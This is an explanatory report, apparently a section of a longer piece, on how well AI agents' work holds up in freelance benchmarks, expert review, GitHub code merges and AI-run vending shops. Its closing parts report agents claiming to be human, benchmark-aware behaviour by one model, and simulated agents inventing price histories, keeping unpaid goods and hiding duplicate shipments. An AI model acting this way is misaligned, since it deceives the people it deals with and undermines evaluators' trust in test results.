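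Suppose the 94.4 percent agreement rate is the share of deliverables on which two evaluators gave the same verdict. Out of 1,000 deliverables, they would agree on 944. If both accepted 20 of these, roughly in line with first-round scores, they both rejected 924, and only one evaluator accepted each of the other 56. If those 56 were split evenly, each evaluator accepted 48 deliverables, of which the other accepted only 20. So two evaluators could agree 94.4 percent of the time even if each accepted less than half of the deliverables the other accepted.

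The evaluators' agreement with each other is evidence that they weren't guessing. When they compared two agents' deliverables and could choose either one or call it even, they agreed 56.9 percent of the time, against 33 percent by chance. They picked opposite winners 5.9 percent of the time, against 22 percent by chance. The final verdicts are also more reliable than individual ones because they come from a majority vote, and in the first round the researchers rechecked every acceptance.

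The check for wrong rejections was lighter. Two of the paper's authors regraded one deliverable from each of 50 randomly chosen projects and found no case in which evaluators had wrongly preferred the human version. With no errors in 50, the true error rate could still be as high as 5.8 percent at 95 percent confidence. That would mean about 14 wrong rejections in 240 projects, more than twice the six projects Manus completed. The best guess is still that there were few or none, but the check can't rule out that Manus's real completion rate was about 8 percent.

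Mazeika and colleagues expect agreement to fall as the work becomes harder to judge, and suggest using more experienced evaluators and allowing more time. A new agreement figure would be far more informative than the old one, because two evaluators who accepted work at random at Fable 5.2's rate of 41.3 percent would agree about 52 percent of the time. Agreement near 94 percent would therefore be impressive. Brand and Burnham noted in February that neither benchmark's developers had said how many people judge each deliverable in the rounds after the original papers.

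#### The professional's version as the standard

The evaluators know which files came from an AI, and their training covered typical AI mistakes, such as unreadable text in images and a design that changes from one file to the next. This helps them find real faults, but it could also make them harsher on the AI than on a person. GDPval, by contrast, tries to hide who made each file.

Mazeika and colleagues don't report giving the same briefs to a second group of freelancers, so it is also unclear how far 41.3 percent is from human performance. Evaluators would surely reject some of the second group's work as worse than the original, so a competent freelancer would probably score well below 100 percent. A human control group would be expensive, at an average of 28.9 hours per project, but even 50 projects would give a useful estimate.

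### Six projects and 38 projects

If the 240 projects count as a random sample of similar work, the usual formula gives the standard error of the automation rate:

Standard error = √(p(1 − p) ÷ n)

where p is the share of projects accepted and n is the number of projects. For Manus, with 6 of 240, p is 0.025 and the standard error is 1.0 percentage points. Going 1.96 standard errors in each direction gives a 95 percent interval of 0.5 to 4.5 percent.

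This formula is unreliable when there are only a few successes. Wilson's interval works better:

Interval = (p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

with z = 1.96. The results for three agents are:

| Agent | Projects accepted | Automation rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manus | 6 | 2.5% | 1.2% to 5.3% |
| Fable 5 | 38 | 15.8% | 11.8% to 21.0% |
| Fable 5.2 | 99 | 41.3% | 35.2% to 47.6% |

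The three intervals don't overlap, but the uncertainty is much larger relative to the score at the bottom of the table. The upper end of Manus's interval is more than four times the lower end, so a claim that scores have risen "sixteenfold" since October 2025 is far less precise than it sounds.

Closer scores need a different calculation because the agents attempt the same projects. Fable 5 completed 38 and Opus 4.8 completed 20, but the calculation depends on how many projects only one of them completed. If Fable 5 completed everything Opus 4.8 did, there were 18 such projects, all in Fable 5's favour. If they had no successes in common, there were 58, split 38 to 20. The difference of 18 is 4.2 standard errors in the first case and 2.4 in the second, so Fable 5's lead is statistically significant either way. The one-project difference between Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra is not statistically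 significant.

GDPval has 220 public assignments, so a score of 84.9 percent has a sampling error of at most about five points in either direction.

None of these intervals allows for grading mistakes, or for the possibility that the projects aren't typical of freelance work.

### Which projects got in

Mazeika and colleagues excluded about 20 of Upwork's 64 categories of work before they began collecting projects (the paper gives the number remaining as 43 in one place and 45 in another), and the finished index covers 23. They hired 358 freelancers to supply samples and gathered 550 projects, of which 240 passed the checks.

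Some of these choices make the score too low as an estimate of how well an agent would do on all remote freelance work, and others make it too high.

| Choice | Probable effect on the automation rate |
|---|---|
| Leaving out content writing, business writing and copywriting | Too low, since AI could already do many of these jobs |
| Leaving out back-end programming and desktop applications, which evaluators can't judge in a web viewer | Too low, since code is one of AI's strengths |
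| Adding 33 high-quality examples of digital work found online | Too low, since the professional's version is harder to match |
| Leaving out client contact, teamwork and open-ended contracts | Too high, since agents would have to ask questions, negotiate and keep track of changes |
| Completing and tidying every brief | Too high, since a real client's first message often leaves something out |
| Buying old work for an average of $41 | Unclear |
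| Using freelancers' own figures for times and prices | None, though it affects dollars earned |

Leaving out writing jobs probably mattered most in the first round. If writing jobs made up a tenth of the market and agents could complete half of them, including them would have raised Manus's score from 2.5 to about 7 percent, but would raise Fable 5.2's only from 41 to 42. The lack of conversations with clients may now matter more, because agents can do a growing share of the jobs that come with complete instructions.

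Mazeika and colleagues argue that the index is close to the real market because its average completion time matches that of 275 jobs done by a random sample of 60 Upwork freelancers. Their comparison of the kinds of work is weaker because it counts Upwork's categories rather than its jobs, which they acknowledge lean more towards software.

The $41 payments are harder to interpret. Brand and Burnham say they don't know what nuance the tasks may lack if the people who supplied them had too little incentive to make them realistic. A freelancer might send a showpiece, which would be hard for an AI to match, or whatever small job was easiest to find. The freelancers also had to confirm that they had the right to sell the work, which probably excluded many projects for large companies, because those companies often keep the rights.

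Inaccurate times could affect the finding that agents do no worse on longer projects. Errors in the reported hours put some short projects among the long ones and vice versa, which makes any real decline in performance look smaller. Times are also missing for 16 percent of projects. Brand and Burnham find the reported times fairly plausible because they correlate well with the fees, but errors could still hide a modest decline.

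### Leaks and practice

The Remote Labor Index is fairly well protected against developers training on its tasks, because most of its projects are private and a search engine finds none of the briefs. Some of the human deliverables from outside Upwork exist online, though not as complete packages, so agents have a list of websites they may not visit. Brand and Burnham point out that archives and other sites may host copies. When a model runs on its developer's servers, each test also sends the developer the brief and input files, but not the finished human work.

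GDPval is more exposed, because its published scores come from the 220 public assignments. Mercor has written additional assignments of the same kind and kept them private. It reports these scores:

| Model | Public assignments | Private assignments | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 78.6% | 65.3% | 13.3 |
| Opus 5 | 85.6% | 62.9% | 22.7 |
| Grok 4.6 | 86.0% | 61.8% | 24.2 |
| Opus 4.8 | 84.5% | 58.9% | 25.6 |
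| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 85.2% | 57.8% | 27.4 |

We would expect drops this large if developers had trained their models on the public set or on close imitations of it. The private assignments may also be harder, but that alone would not obviously move Fable 5 from last place to first. At least some of the difference may therefore come from how much each model was trained on assignments like the public ones.

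Mercor's GDPval figures are not conclusive. According to its *Benchmarking methodology*, an AI model, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, grades the runs, and seven assignments with video or archive files are left out. The scores are averages of that model's grades, so they can't be compared directly with OpenAI's win-or-tie rates, which come from human experts. Mercor also supplies AI developers, which gives it a commercial interest in private tests.

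GDPval also gets slightly easier with time. Brand and Burnham estimate that about 5 percent of its tasks are set at a time that has now passed. One asks for an analysis forecasting the energy market in the first half of 2025, and an agent with web access can now look up what happened.

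## What is an agent worth when a person must check its work?

GDPval and the Remote Labor Index both score an AI's work before anyone corrects it, but an employer can have a person check the work before using it. An accountant can ask a model for a draft report, read it, and either send it out or write a new one. This may save time even if the accountant rejects most of the drafts, so an agent can be worth money long before anyone could leave it to work alone.

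### Draft, check and redo

Patwardhan and colleagues calculate the savings for a procedure they call "try 1 time, then fix it". An expert gives the assignment to the model, reviews the draft, and does the whole job personally if the draft isn't good enough. On average this takes:

Expected time = M + R + (1 − w) × H

M is the time the model takes, R is the time the expert spends reviewing its draft, and H is the time the expert would need to do the job unaided. The win rate, w, is the chance that graders prefer the model's draft to the professional's. Every assignment takes M and R, but the expert spends H only when the draft fails, which happens with probability 1 − w.

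Over GDPval's 220 public assignments, H averaged 404 minutes and R averaged 109. GPT-5 took about 4.5 minutes and had a win rate of 39 percent:

4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404 = 360 minutes

The expert saves 44 minutes and works 1.12 times as fast. If we compare only the model's time with the expert's, GPT-5 is 90 times as fast. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) points out that OpenAI's launch announcement used a figure of this kind, "roughly 100x faster and 100x cheaper".

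The saving is small because the time saved by good drafts is nearly offset by the time lost on bad ones. A good draft saves the expert about 290 minutes, while a bad one adds 113.5 minutes of waiting and reading to the job. The gains and losses are equal when the win rate w is (M + R) ÷ H, which is 113.5 ÷ 404, or about 28 percent. Below that rate, using the model makes the expert slower.

| Model | Win rate | Speed, model's time only | Speed with one draft | Speed with repeated drafts |
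|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 327× | 0.87× | 0.46× |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 186× | 1.02× | 1.06× |
| o3 | 35.2% | 161× | 1.08× | 1.28× |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 90× | 1.12× | 1.39× |

GPT-4o was the fastest of the four models, but using it would have added about an hour to the average assignment.

In the last column, the expert keeps asking for new drafts until one is good enough. This takes (M + R) ÷ w on average, or 291 minutes for GPT-5. The break-even point is still 28 percent, because after each failure the expert faces the same choice as at the start. The calculation assumes that every new draft has the same chance of success, but an expert might wait forever on an assignment the model can't do. Patwardhan and colleagues think their method underestimates the models overall, since a real expert would improve the instructions after a failure and review later drafts faster.

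By April 2026, OpenAI was reporting a win-or-tie rate of 84.9 percent for GPT-5.5. As an illustration, suppose that every tie counts as a success and that the other numbers stay as they were for GPT-5:

4.5 + 109 + 0.151 × 404 = 174.5 minutes

The expert would then work 2.3 times as fast. Review would take up 62 percent of the remaining time, so further improvements in the model would matter less. Lijo calculates that even a model that never failed would make the expert only 3.56 times as fast, unless checking also became quicker. *Queue & AI* (2026) likewise argues that the bottleneck moves from producing work to verifying it.

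### What the formula leaves out

Some of the omissions make GPT-5 look less useful than it was. The formula assumes the expert redoes every losing draft from scratch, although many needed only a correction. Lijo therefore treats 1.12 as the low end of a range. The high end, 3.56, assumes that fixing a failed draft takes no time. The win rate is also a strict test, since at least 82 percent of GPT-5's deliverables were usable. Using that figure instead of the win rate would give a 2.2-fold gain.

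Patwardhan and colleagues also leave out the time people spend reviewing each other's work. If a supervisor would spend 109 minutes on the professional's version too, GPT-5's gain rises to about 1.2. The average human time is also uncertain, because the cost analysis uses 404 minutes but a table elsewhere in the paper gives 9.49 hours, or 569 minutes, for the same 220 assignments. With the higher number, the gain is 1.24-fold and the break-even win rate is 20 percent.

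Other omissions make the model look more useful than it was. The formula leaves out the time someone spends writing the instructions. GDPval's detailed requests may well have taken a long time to write, and GPT-5's whole advantage disappears if the expert needs more than 44 minutes to write one. One Useful Thing's *Management as AI superpower*, which explains the same trade-off for managers, does count the time spent writing prompts. It assumes a seven-hour task, a one-hour review and a 72 percent chance of success, and estimates a saving of three hours. Without prompt-writing time, the formula would give four.

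The formula's most serious omission is the cost of mistakes the expert misses. It assumes that the expert spots every bad draft, and Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that it ignores catastrophic errors, which can be disproportionately expensive in some fields.

Lijo proposes a way to include them, the break-even defect cost:

Break-even defect cost = minutes saved per task ÷ extra errors let through per task

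Suppose one more serious error per hundred assignments gets through with GPT-5 than without it. The 44 minutes saved on each assignment add up to about 73 hours over the hundred, so the model is worth using only if the error takes less time than that to put right. A wrong figure in an internal memo probably takes less, but a wrong dose in a care plan could take far more.

Real time savings can be much less attractive by this measure. Lijo applies it to an experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues, who gave consultants a task chosen because GPT-4 handled it badly. Consultants working without AI took 37.7 minutes and were right 84.5 percent of the time. Those with GPT-4 and some training in prompting took 26.2 minutes and were right 60 percent of the time. They saved 11.5 minutes each but gave about one extra wrong answer for every four people. The saving is worthwhile only if someone can catch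 and undo a wrong answer in under 47 minutes, longer than the whole task took without AI.

#### Who does the checking

The reviewer's skill and motives also affect how many errors get through. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a worker who can do a task alone, pass it to an AI, or pass it to an AI and check the result. In the paper's main example, the worker succeeds 75 percent of the time and the AI 65 percent. A worker who caught every AI error and redid those tasks would succeed 91 percent of the time, and one who checked nothing would succeed 65 percent. To do as well as when working alone, the worker has to catch about 38 percent of the AI's errors and redo those tasks.

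Workers in the model may not check that much. They do the checking, but the employer bears most of the loss from a mistake, so a worker who is slow at finding errors may do best to delegate the task and barely look at the result. The employer can end up with worse work than before, even if everyone acts rationally. Small differences in checking ability can also determine whether workers check carefully or not at all. This theoretical result doesn't show how often this happens in offices, but it is a good reason not to assume a perfect reviewer, as GDPval does.

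How much the reviewer trusts the AI also matters. Lijo tested this by having an AI model review AI-written financial briefs, some of which contained one deliberately wrong figure. In one test, 30 percent of the briefs contained an error, but the prompt gave the error rate as 3 percent. The reviewer checked no figures in 29 of 40 briefs, and 22.5 percent of all the briefs went out with a wrong figure. When the prompt gave the true rate, none did. The experiment covered only one reviewer model, whose prompt stated the costs of checking and of errors, so it can't show how people would behave.

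### One round of feedback

Upwork's UpBench tests a different kind of help, in which an expert tells the agent what is wrong and the agent tries again. Yi and colleagues had experienced freelancers write a checklist of 5 to 20 pass-or-fail requirements for each of the 322 jobs. Each requirement is critical, important, optional, or a "pitfall" that the work must avoid. Freelancers from the same group graded the agent's work against the checklists and commented on each point, and the agent used the comments to produce a second version.

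| Model | Completion rate, first attempt | After one round of feedback | Extra jobs completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 39.8% | 51.2% | 37 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 19.9% | 32.3% | 40 |
| GPT-5 | 19.6% | 33.5% | 45 |

All three models are now old, and today's agents would probably do much better.

Upwork (2025) announced a boost of up to 70 percent from people and agents working together. That figure is GPT-5's relative improvement, from 63 completed jobs to 108, which left two thirds of the jobs incomplete. Upwork makes its money from a marketplace for human freelancers, so it has a commercial interest in showing that agents need them.

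The results also don't show how much of the improvement came from the feedback. Yi and colleagues never gave the agents a second attempt without it, and some failed jobs would probably have passed on a retry. They graded the second version against the same checklist, so an agent only had to fix the points the grader had marked as failed.

The jobs are easy by the standards of the marketplace. Upwork says that 90 percent had budgets between $10 and $200, and that it excluded the open-ended and complex projects that make up the vast majority of work on its platform. But the agents were also badly equipped. They could read attachments and save files but had no web access, so no model could have done one of Upwork's five sample jobs, which asks the freelancer to copy a list of American banks from a website.

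The checklists also leave out much of what a client cares about, because the instructions for writing them ruled out subjective terms such as "high-quality". That rule makes grading more consistent, but it can also distort the result. In another sample job, a client wants a landing page translated into fluent, native Italian. The checklist covers the hyperlinks, the FAQ section, the file format and the word count, but not the quality of the Italian. A clumsy translation could therefore pass, while an excellent one would fail if it were in the wrong file format. This may help explain why Claude completed only 2 of the 12 translation jobs on its first attempt, although language models are usually good at translation. It completed 68 percent of the software jobs.

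### Which jobs justify a person's time

Feedback raises the completion rate, but the expert who gives it has to be paid. Yi and colleagues weigh the two with a simple rule for the expected value of a job:

Expected value = s × V − c

Here s is the chance of success, V is what the finished job is worth to the client, and c is the cost of the method. A more expensive and more reliable method (H) is better than a cheaper one (L) when the job is worth more than the break-even value:

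V* = (c_H − c_L) ÷ (s_H − s_L)

This example uses Claude Sonnet 4's two completion rates and invented figures for everything else. An attempt by the agent alone costs $1, an attempt with expert checking and one round of feedback costs $9, and a freelancer costs $60 and succeeds 95 percent of the time. Checking and feedback add $8 to the cost and 11.4 percentage points to the success rate, so they pay off for jobs worth more than 8 ÷ 0.114, or about $70. Hiring the freelancer instead adds another $51 and 43.8 points, so it pays off for jobs worth more than 51 ÷ 0.438, or about $116.

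| Value of the job | Agent alone | Agent with feedback | Freelancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| $40 | **$14.92** | $11.48 | −$22.00 |
| $100 | $38.80 | **$42.20** | $35.00 |
| $200 | $78.60 | $93.40 | **$130.00** |

The agent is the best choice for the $40 job, even though it fails six times out of ten, because a failure costs only a dollar.

The rule treats a failed job as worth nothing, but a failure could also do damage. If a failure costs the client an extra amount D, the expected value becomes s × V − (1 − s) × D − c, and the choice of method depends on V + D instead of V. If a failure on the $100 job would cost the client another $50, the client should compare $150 with the break-even values, and so should hire the freelancer. Yi and colleagues call their economic analysis illustrative and note that it leaves out adjustments for risk.

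As agents improve, a job must be worth more to justify hiring a person. An agent that succeeded 90 percent of the time and still cost $1 would be a better choice than the freelancer for any job worth less than $1,180, if its failures did no damage.

### A service that combines the two

The rule compares people and agents in theory, while Toloka's *Tendem* (2025) reports a real comparison on 94 tasks modelled on common freelance jobs in sales, operations, marketing and data analysis. Tendem is Toloka's own commercial service, in which an AI agent does most of the routine work and human experts supervise the risky steps, correct the results and review uncertain cases. The study compared it with freelancers hired on Upwork and with OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent working alone. Graders didn't know which of the three had produced each result.

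| | Tendem | Upwork freelancers | ChatGPT Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rated "Good" (ready for the client) | 74.5% | 53.2% | 40.4% |
| Rated "Bad" | 8.5% | 21.3% | 36.2% |
| Median price | $32 | $50 | Subscription |
| Average price | $69.20 | $48 | Subscription |
| Median time to delivery | 16.4 hours | 35 hours | About 6 minutes |

Tendem's lead over the freelancers is too large to be due to chance. Its price advantage depends on which average is used, because a few tasks were expensive and needed a lot of expert work. Dividing the average price by the share of Good results gives about $93 per Good result for Tendem and $90 for the freelancers. A company with many tasks would therefore get better and faster work from Tendem for about the same money.

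The comparison favours Tendem in some ways. Toloka designed the test and hired the graders, and only one grader reviewed each task. It usually hired the cheapest freelancer with a job success score above 80 percent, so better-paid freelancers might have done better. Nobody told the freelancers not to use AI, so some of the "human" work may have been partly done by AI.

It is also unclear how much the human experts contributed. Tendem's AI agent is different from ChatGPT Agent, and Toloka didn't run it without the experts on the 94 tasks. The 34-point lead over ChatGPT Agent could come from the experts, a better agent, or both.

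Only about half of the freelancers' work was ready for the client, which suggests that the 95 percent success rate in the example above is too high and that human freelancers would score well below 100 percent on the Remote Labor Index.

### Value and autonomy

An agent can save working time even if few of its projects are accepted. The average project in the Remote Labor Index takes 28.9 hours, and evaluators needed no more than 20 minutes to judge one. By GDPval's formula, trying an agent first saves time if it succeeds on more than about 1.2 percent of projects. The Center for AI Safety reports a 6.3 percent success rate for GPT-5.5, which would save nearly an hour and a half per project on average.

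Money is a stricter test, because the agent has a budget of $50. If it spends all of that and the client's 20 minutes cost $7, the agent has to succeed on about 9 percent of projects, at the average price of $633, to pay for itself. GPT-5.5 would therefore lose money. With the $150 budget that Fable 5 had, the threshold is about 25 percent, and Fable 5.2's 41.3 percent is well above that. These estimates are probably optimistic, since the evaluators could compare the agent's work with a professional's and a real client could not. Accepted projects may also be cheaper than average.

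The automation rate and UpBench's first-attempt completion rate measure autonomy, because nobody helps the agent before grading. GDPval's win rate does too, but the speed-up calculated from it describes an expert and a model together. If reviews took half as long, GPT-5's speed-up would rise from 1.12-fold to 1.32-fold with no change in the model. Tendem's 74.5 percent also describes a team, and Toloka doesn't report how many hours the experts worked, so the result is almost no evidence of how far the agent could get alone.

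For an agent to work without checks, its errors have to be rare enough that looking for them costs more than they do. In Lijo's model, checking stops being worthwhile when the error rate falls below

Threshold = time to find an error ÷ (cost of a missed error − cost of fixing a found one)

If it takes 5 minutes on average to check a piece of work for errors, 10 to fix an error and 600 to deal with one that got through, checking saves time unless the error rate is below about 0.85 percent. GPT-5.5 lost 15 percent of its comparisons on GDPval. Many of those losses were probably usable work, but an employer with these checking and repair times could stop checking only if the rate of real errors were below that threshold.

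The employer also needs evidence that the rate is that low. To be 95 percent confident, the employer needs 352 drafts of the same kind of work in a row without an error, and someone has to check every one. The evidence is easier to get when mistakes cost less. In Lijo's experiment with financial briefs, checking every figure was worthwhile only if more than 4.5 percent of drafts had an error. The AI that wrote the drafts made no mistakes of its own in 140 briefs, which puts its error rate below about 2.1 percent. Having a second model review its work found nothing to correct, cost 2.2 times as much as having one stronger model write the brief alone, and took 3.2 times as long.

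## What happens to agents' work and earnings outside benchmarks?

Software is the easiest field for observing how real reviewers judge AI's work, because many of their decisions are public on GitHub, a site that hosts code. A programmer who wants to change a project's code submits a pull request, a bundle of proposed changes, and one of the project's maintainers merges it into the code or rejects it. SWE-Lancer credits a patch with its full price once it passes the tests, but a maintainer can reject a patch that passes them all.

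### Code that passes the tests

To find out how often maintainers would accept AI-written patches, METR (2026) collected patches that five models had written for SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real issues from open-source projects. Four maintainers from three of those projects reviewed 296 patches, 265 of which had passed the benchmark's tests, without knowing whether a person or an AI had written each one. Their decisions were hypothetical because METR used private copies of the projects, so "accepted" means that a maintainer considered the patch fit to merge.

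The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged, and accepted only 68 percent of them. METR therefore divides each model's acceptance rate by 68 percent, so a rate of 34 percent becomes 50 percent. Even after this correction, maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI patches that passed the tests. The models scored 24 percentage points lower on average when maintainers judged their patches than when the automated grader did.

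The correction is uncertain because the 68 percent rate for human patches comes from a small sample (32 of 47). The true rate could plausibly be between 54 and 80 percent, and METR's margins of error don't include this uncertainty. But even at 54 percent, the gap would still be about 15 points.

Some of the rejected patches didn't fix the problem or broke other code. Others worked but were long-winded or ignored the project's conventions. GPT-5 was much weaker on code quality than Anthropic's models. METR doesn't treat the result as a limit on what the models can do, because each agent had one attempt and couldn't respond to comments, as human contributors usually can. But METR also told the maintainers to overlook missing tests, though a real project might require them. All five models are now more than a year old. METR suspects that similar lessons apply to other benchmarks, including GDPval-AA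 and UpBench.

### Merge rates on GitHub

Maintainers accept most of the pull requests that coding agents submit. *When AI Teammates Meet Code Review* (2026) covers 33,596 pull requests from five agents. Projects merged 71.5 percent of them, closed 21.6 percent without merging, and had not yet decided on the rest.

That average mostly reflects OpenAI's Codex, which had a merge rate of 82.6 percent, against 53.8 percent for Cognition's Devin and 43.0 percent for GitHub's Copilot. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026), which analyses the same number of pull requests, attributes 21,799 of them to Codex. Without Codex, the merge rate would be about 51 percent. The median decision on a Codex pull request took less than an hour, so the people approving them were probably often the developers who had just asked for the change. The merge rate also varied by type of work, from 84 percent for documentation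 to 64 percent for bug fixes and 55 percent for changes meant to make software faster.

Whether a project accepts an agent's patch may depend as much on the project's habits as on the patch itself. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined agents' attempts to fix slow software. Projects that had merged over 90 percent of their earlier agent pull requests accepted 84 percent of these fixes, while projects that had merged at most 40 percent accepted 33 percent. Among Copilot fixes that maintainers accepted or rejected without comment, the two groups had similar descriptions and sizes, and differed mainly in which projects Copilot had sent them to.

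Agents and people are hard to compare by how often projects accept their work. *Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?* (2026) studied code that sets up servers and cloud services. Projects merged 87.4 percent of the pull requests from agents whose involvement wasn't disclosed and 78.9 percent of those from people. Within the same project, however, the agents' rate was 4 percentage points lower than people's.

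An invented example shows how both can be true. Project A merges 95 percent of people's pull requests and 91 percent of agents', while project B merges 60 percent of people's and 56 percent of agents'. If people send half their pull requests to each project, their overall merge rate is 77.5 percent. If agents send 90 percent of theirs to project A, their overall rate is 87.5 percent, even though their rate is lower than people's in each project. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) describes another study with a similar result, in which projects merged pull requests made with Claude Code less often than the same developers' own work.

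Merge rates also don't show much of a trend. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that they fluctuated from quarter to quarter. Agents may be taking on harder changes as they improve, which would keep the rate flat. The paper also ranks Claude first, while the larger count has Codex well ahead.

### Twice as many pull requests

Companies see more of what happens after a merge. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a target of doubling merged pull requests per engineer with AI, and the company reached it in the tenth month.

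| | Earlier | Spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Median size of a pull request | 35 lines | 61 lines |
| Share that at least one person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Share with an automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

AI accounts for only part of the doubling. He and colleagues put the gain from AI at 1.46-fold, after comparing each developer's output before and after adoption and adjusting for company-wide changes. They consider even this closer to an upper bound than an industry average, because the company had many new projects and no limit on AI spending. In older projects the gain was 12 percent, too small to distinguish from chance. Spending on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, reached $856 per developer per month, or about $19 per pull request.

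The share of pull requests that were reverts, which undo an earlier change, fell slightly. This is some evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, but weak evidence of good work. A revert happens only when someone notices a fault and decides to remove the change, and people were reviewing a smaller share of changes. Revert rates also don't capture code that works today but will be hard to maintain. By the end, nearly a third of pull requests had no human review, so "accepted" less often meant that a person had checked the change.

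### From code to software that people use

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, tracked more than 100,000 developers on GitHub and matched each one with a similarly active developer from a year earlier. The table gives the combined effect of three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside a developer, and agents that work alone until a task is done.

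| Stage | Output compared with no AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3× |
| Files changed | 3.9× |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8× |
| Pull requests | 2.5× |
| Projects worked on | 1.5× |
| Releases | 1.3× |

Their explanation is that each stage needs human work that AI can't easily replace. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort, which means that more of one makes up for very little of the other. If the two count equally, which is an assumption made here for illustration, the standard formula is:

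Output = (½X⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

X is the amount of code and H is human effort, both set to 1 before AI. With human effort unchanged, doubling the code raises output by 21 percent and multiplying it by 17 raises output by 26 percent. Code beyond that would not noticeably raise output.

The gains shrink again when the software reaches the public. New apps have multiplied since mid-2025 in three of the four marketplaces that Demirer and colleagues studied, but total use of new apps in their first three months hasn't risen in any of them. The extra apps may be poor, or people may need longer to find them. The data can't distinguish between these explanations and don't cover software that companies write for their own use.

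### A shop in an office

An agent that gets pull requests merged may still be unable to find customers and make a profit. In spring 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs, an AI safety testing company, put Claude Sonnet 3.7 in charge of a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office, with a fridge, some baskets and an iPad for payments. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers on Slack, a workplace messaging service. Andon Labs employees restocked the shop and, without telling the agent, acted as its wholesaler.

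Claudius lost money. A customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online, and Claudius only promised to keep the request in mind. It told customers to pay into an account that didn't exist. It bought tungsten cubes, which had become a craze in the office, and sold them at a loss. Customers often talked it into discounts, and it offered 25 percent off to Anthropic employees, who made up about 99 percent of its customers. It agreed to stop giving discounts, then started again within days. For a few hours around 1 April, it claimed to be a person and promised to deliver products in person, wearing a blue blazer.

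The second phase went better. According to Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), weeks with a loss had largely disappeared by December, when there were machines in San Francisco, New York and London. The agent running the shop used newer models, Claude Sonnet 4 and then 4.5, and better tools, which always showed what each item had cost and let it collect payment before placing an order. One of the most useful changes was a rule requiring the agent to research prices and delivery times before making an offer.

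A second agent, acting as chief executive, was much less useful. It cut discounts by about 80 percent but tripled refunds, and it approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them. Anthropic thinks the business may have made money despite this agent.

It is hard to credit the improvement to the models alone, because Anthropic also changed the tools and instructions, and the employees who were its customers had grown tired of pressing for deals. People also still did a lot of the work. They delivered and stacked the goods, approved purchases, and stepped in when the agents got into trouble, for example when both were ready to sign a contract fixing the future price of onions, a type of contract American law has banned since 1958.

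Reporters at the Wall Street Journal took over a similar machine and manipulated it into giving away its whole stock, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). Futurism reports that the machine had started with $1,000 and had ordered a PlayStation 5, wine and a live fish.

Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) covers seven vending machines in the offices of AI and related companies, with total sales of more than $14,000. None of the agents made a meaningful profit, even though staff regularly intervened. One agent, running on Claude Sonnet 4, sold a customer $50,000 of store credit for $1,000 and then let the customer pay the $1,000 out of the credit. It later asked Andon Labs for guidance and cancelled the orders from that promotion. Customers tried to cheat the agents several times a day, which doesn't happen when an agent works from a benchmark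 brief.

### A simulated year

Andon Labs also has a simulated version, which is easier to repeat. In the original simulation, *Vending-Bench* (Petersson, 2025), every model failed in some runs, for instance after misreading a delivery schedule or forgetting an order, and rarely recovered. The failures didn't coincide with the model's context window, the text it can take in at once, filling up, so running out of memory doesn't seem to have caused them.

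The current version, Vending-Bench 2, gives a model $500 and a simulated year to trade, with suppliers who cheat, late deliveries and customers who demand refunds. The score is the bank balance at the end. Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* lists GPT-6 Astra first on its autumn leaderboard, with an average of $15,515 over five runs. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* cites Andon Labs' estimate that a strong human strategy could make about $63,000, four times as much, though no person seems to have played the full year to check.

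Models rank quite differently on Vending-Bench than on freelance projects. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Opus 5.5 averaged $9,235, less than the older Opus 5, although Opus 5.5 led the Remote Labor Index leaderboard that autumn. Fable 5.2, which had 41.3 percent of its freelance projects accepted, came twelfth. According to 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), Fable 5.2 recognised the benchmark and recalled details from the paper about it. It treated a supplier's bankruptcy as a trap and customers' complaints as test questions. It also bargained weakly and placed orders too small to get the wholesale price. Its score is probably a poor guide to how it would run a business that it believed was real.

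An agent can earn a high balance in a simulation through conduct that a real market would punish, because the simulated year ends before a supplier can sue. Andon Labs reports that Opus 5.5 invented price histories to use against suppliers, GPT-6 Sol kept goods it hadn't paid for, and Grok 4.7 followed a written policy of hiding duplicate shipments.

### A shop, a café and the people who work there

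In 2026, Andon Labs moved on to larger businesses. At its San Francisco shop, Andon Market, an agent called Luna hired two full-time workers. Andon Labs is their legal employer and guarantees their pay (Fortune, 2026). According to *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026), Luna dismissed a worker in August who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, but someone first had to remind it of the policy it had written. Schäfer reports in *KI-Geschäft in San Francisco* that the shop was losing money in September, although its staff were happy.

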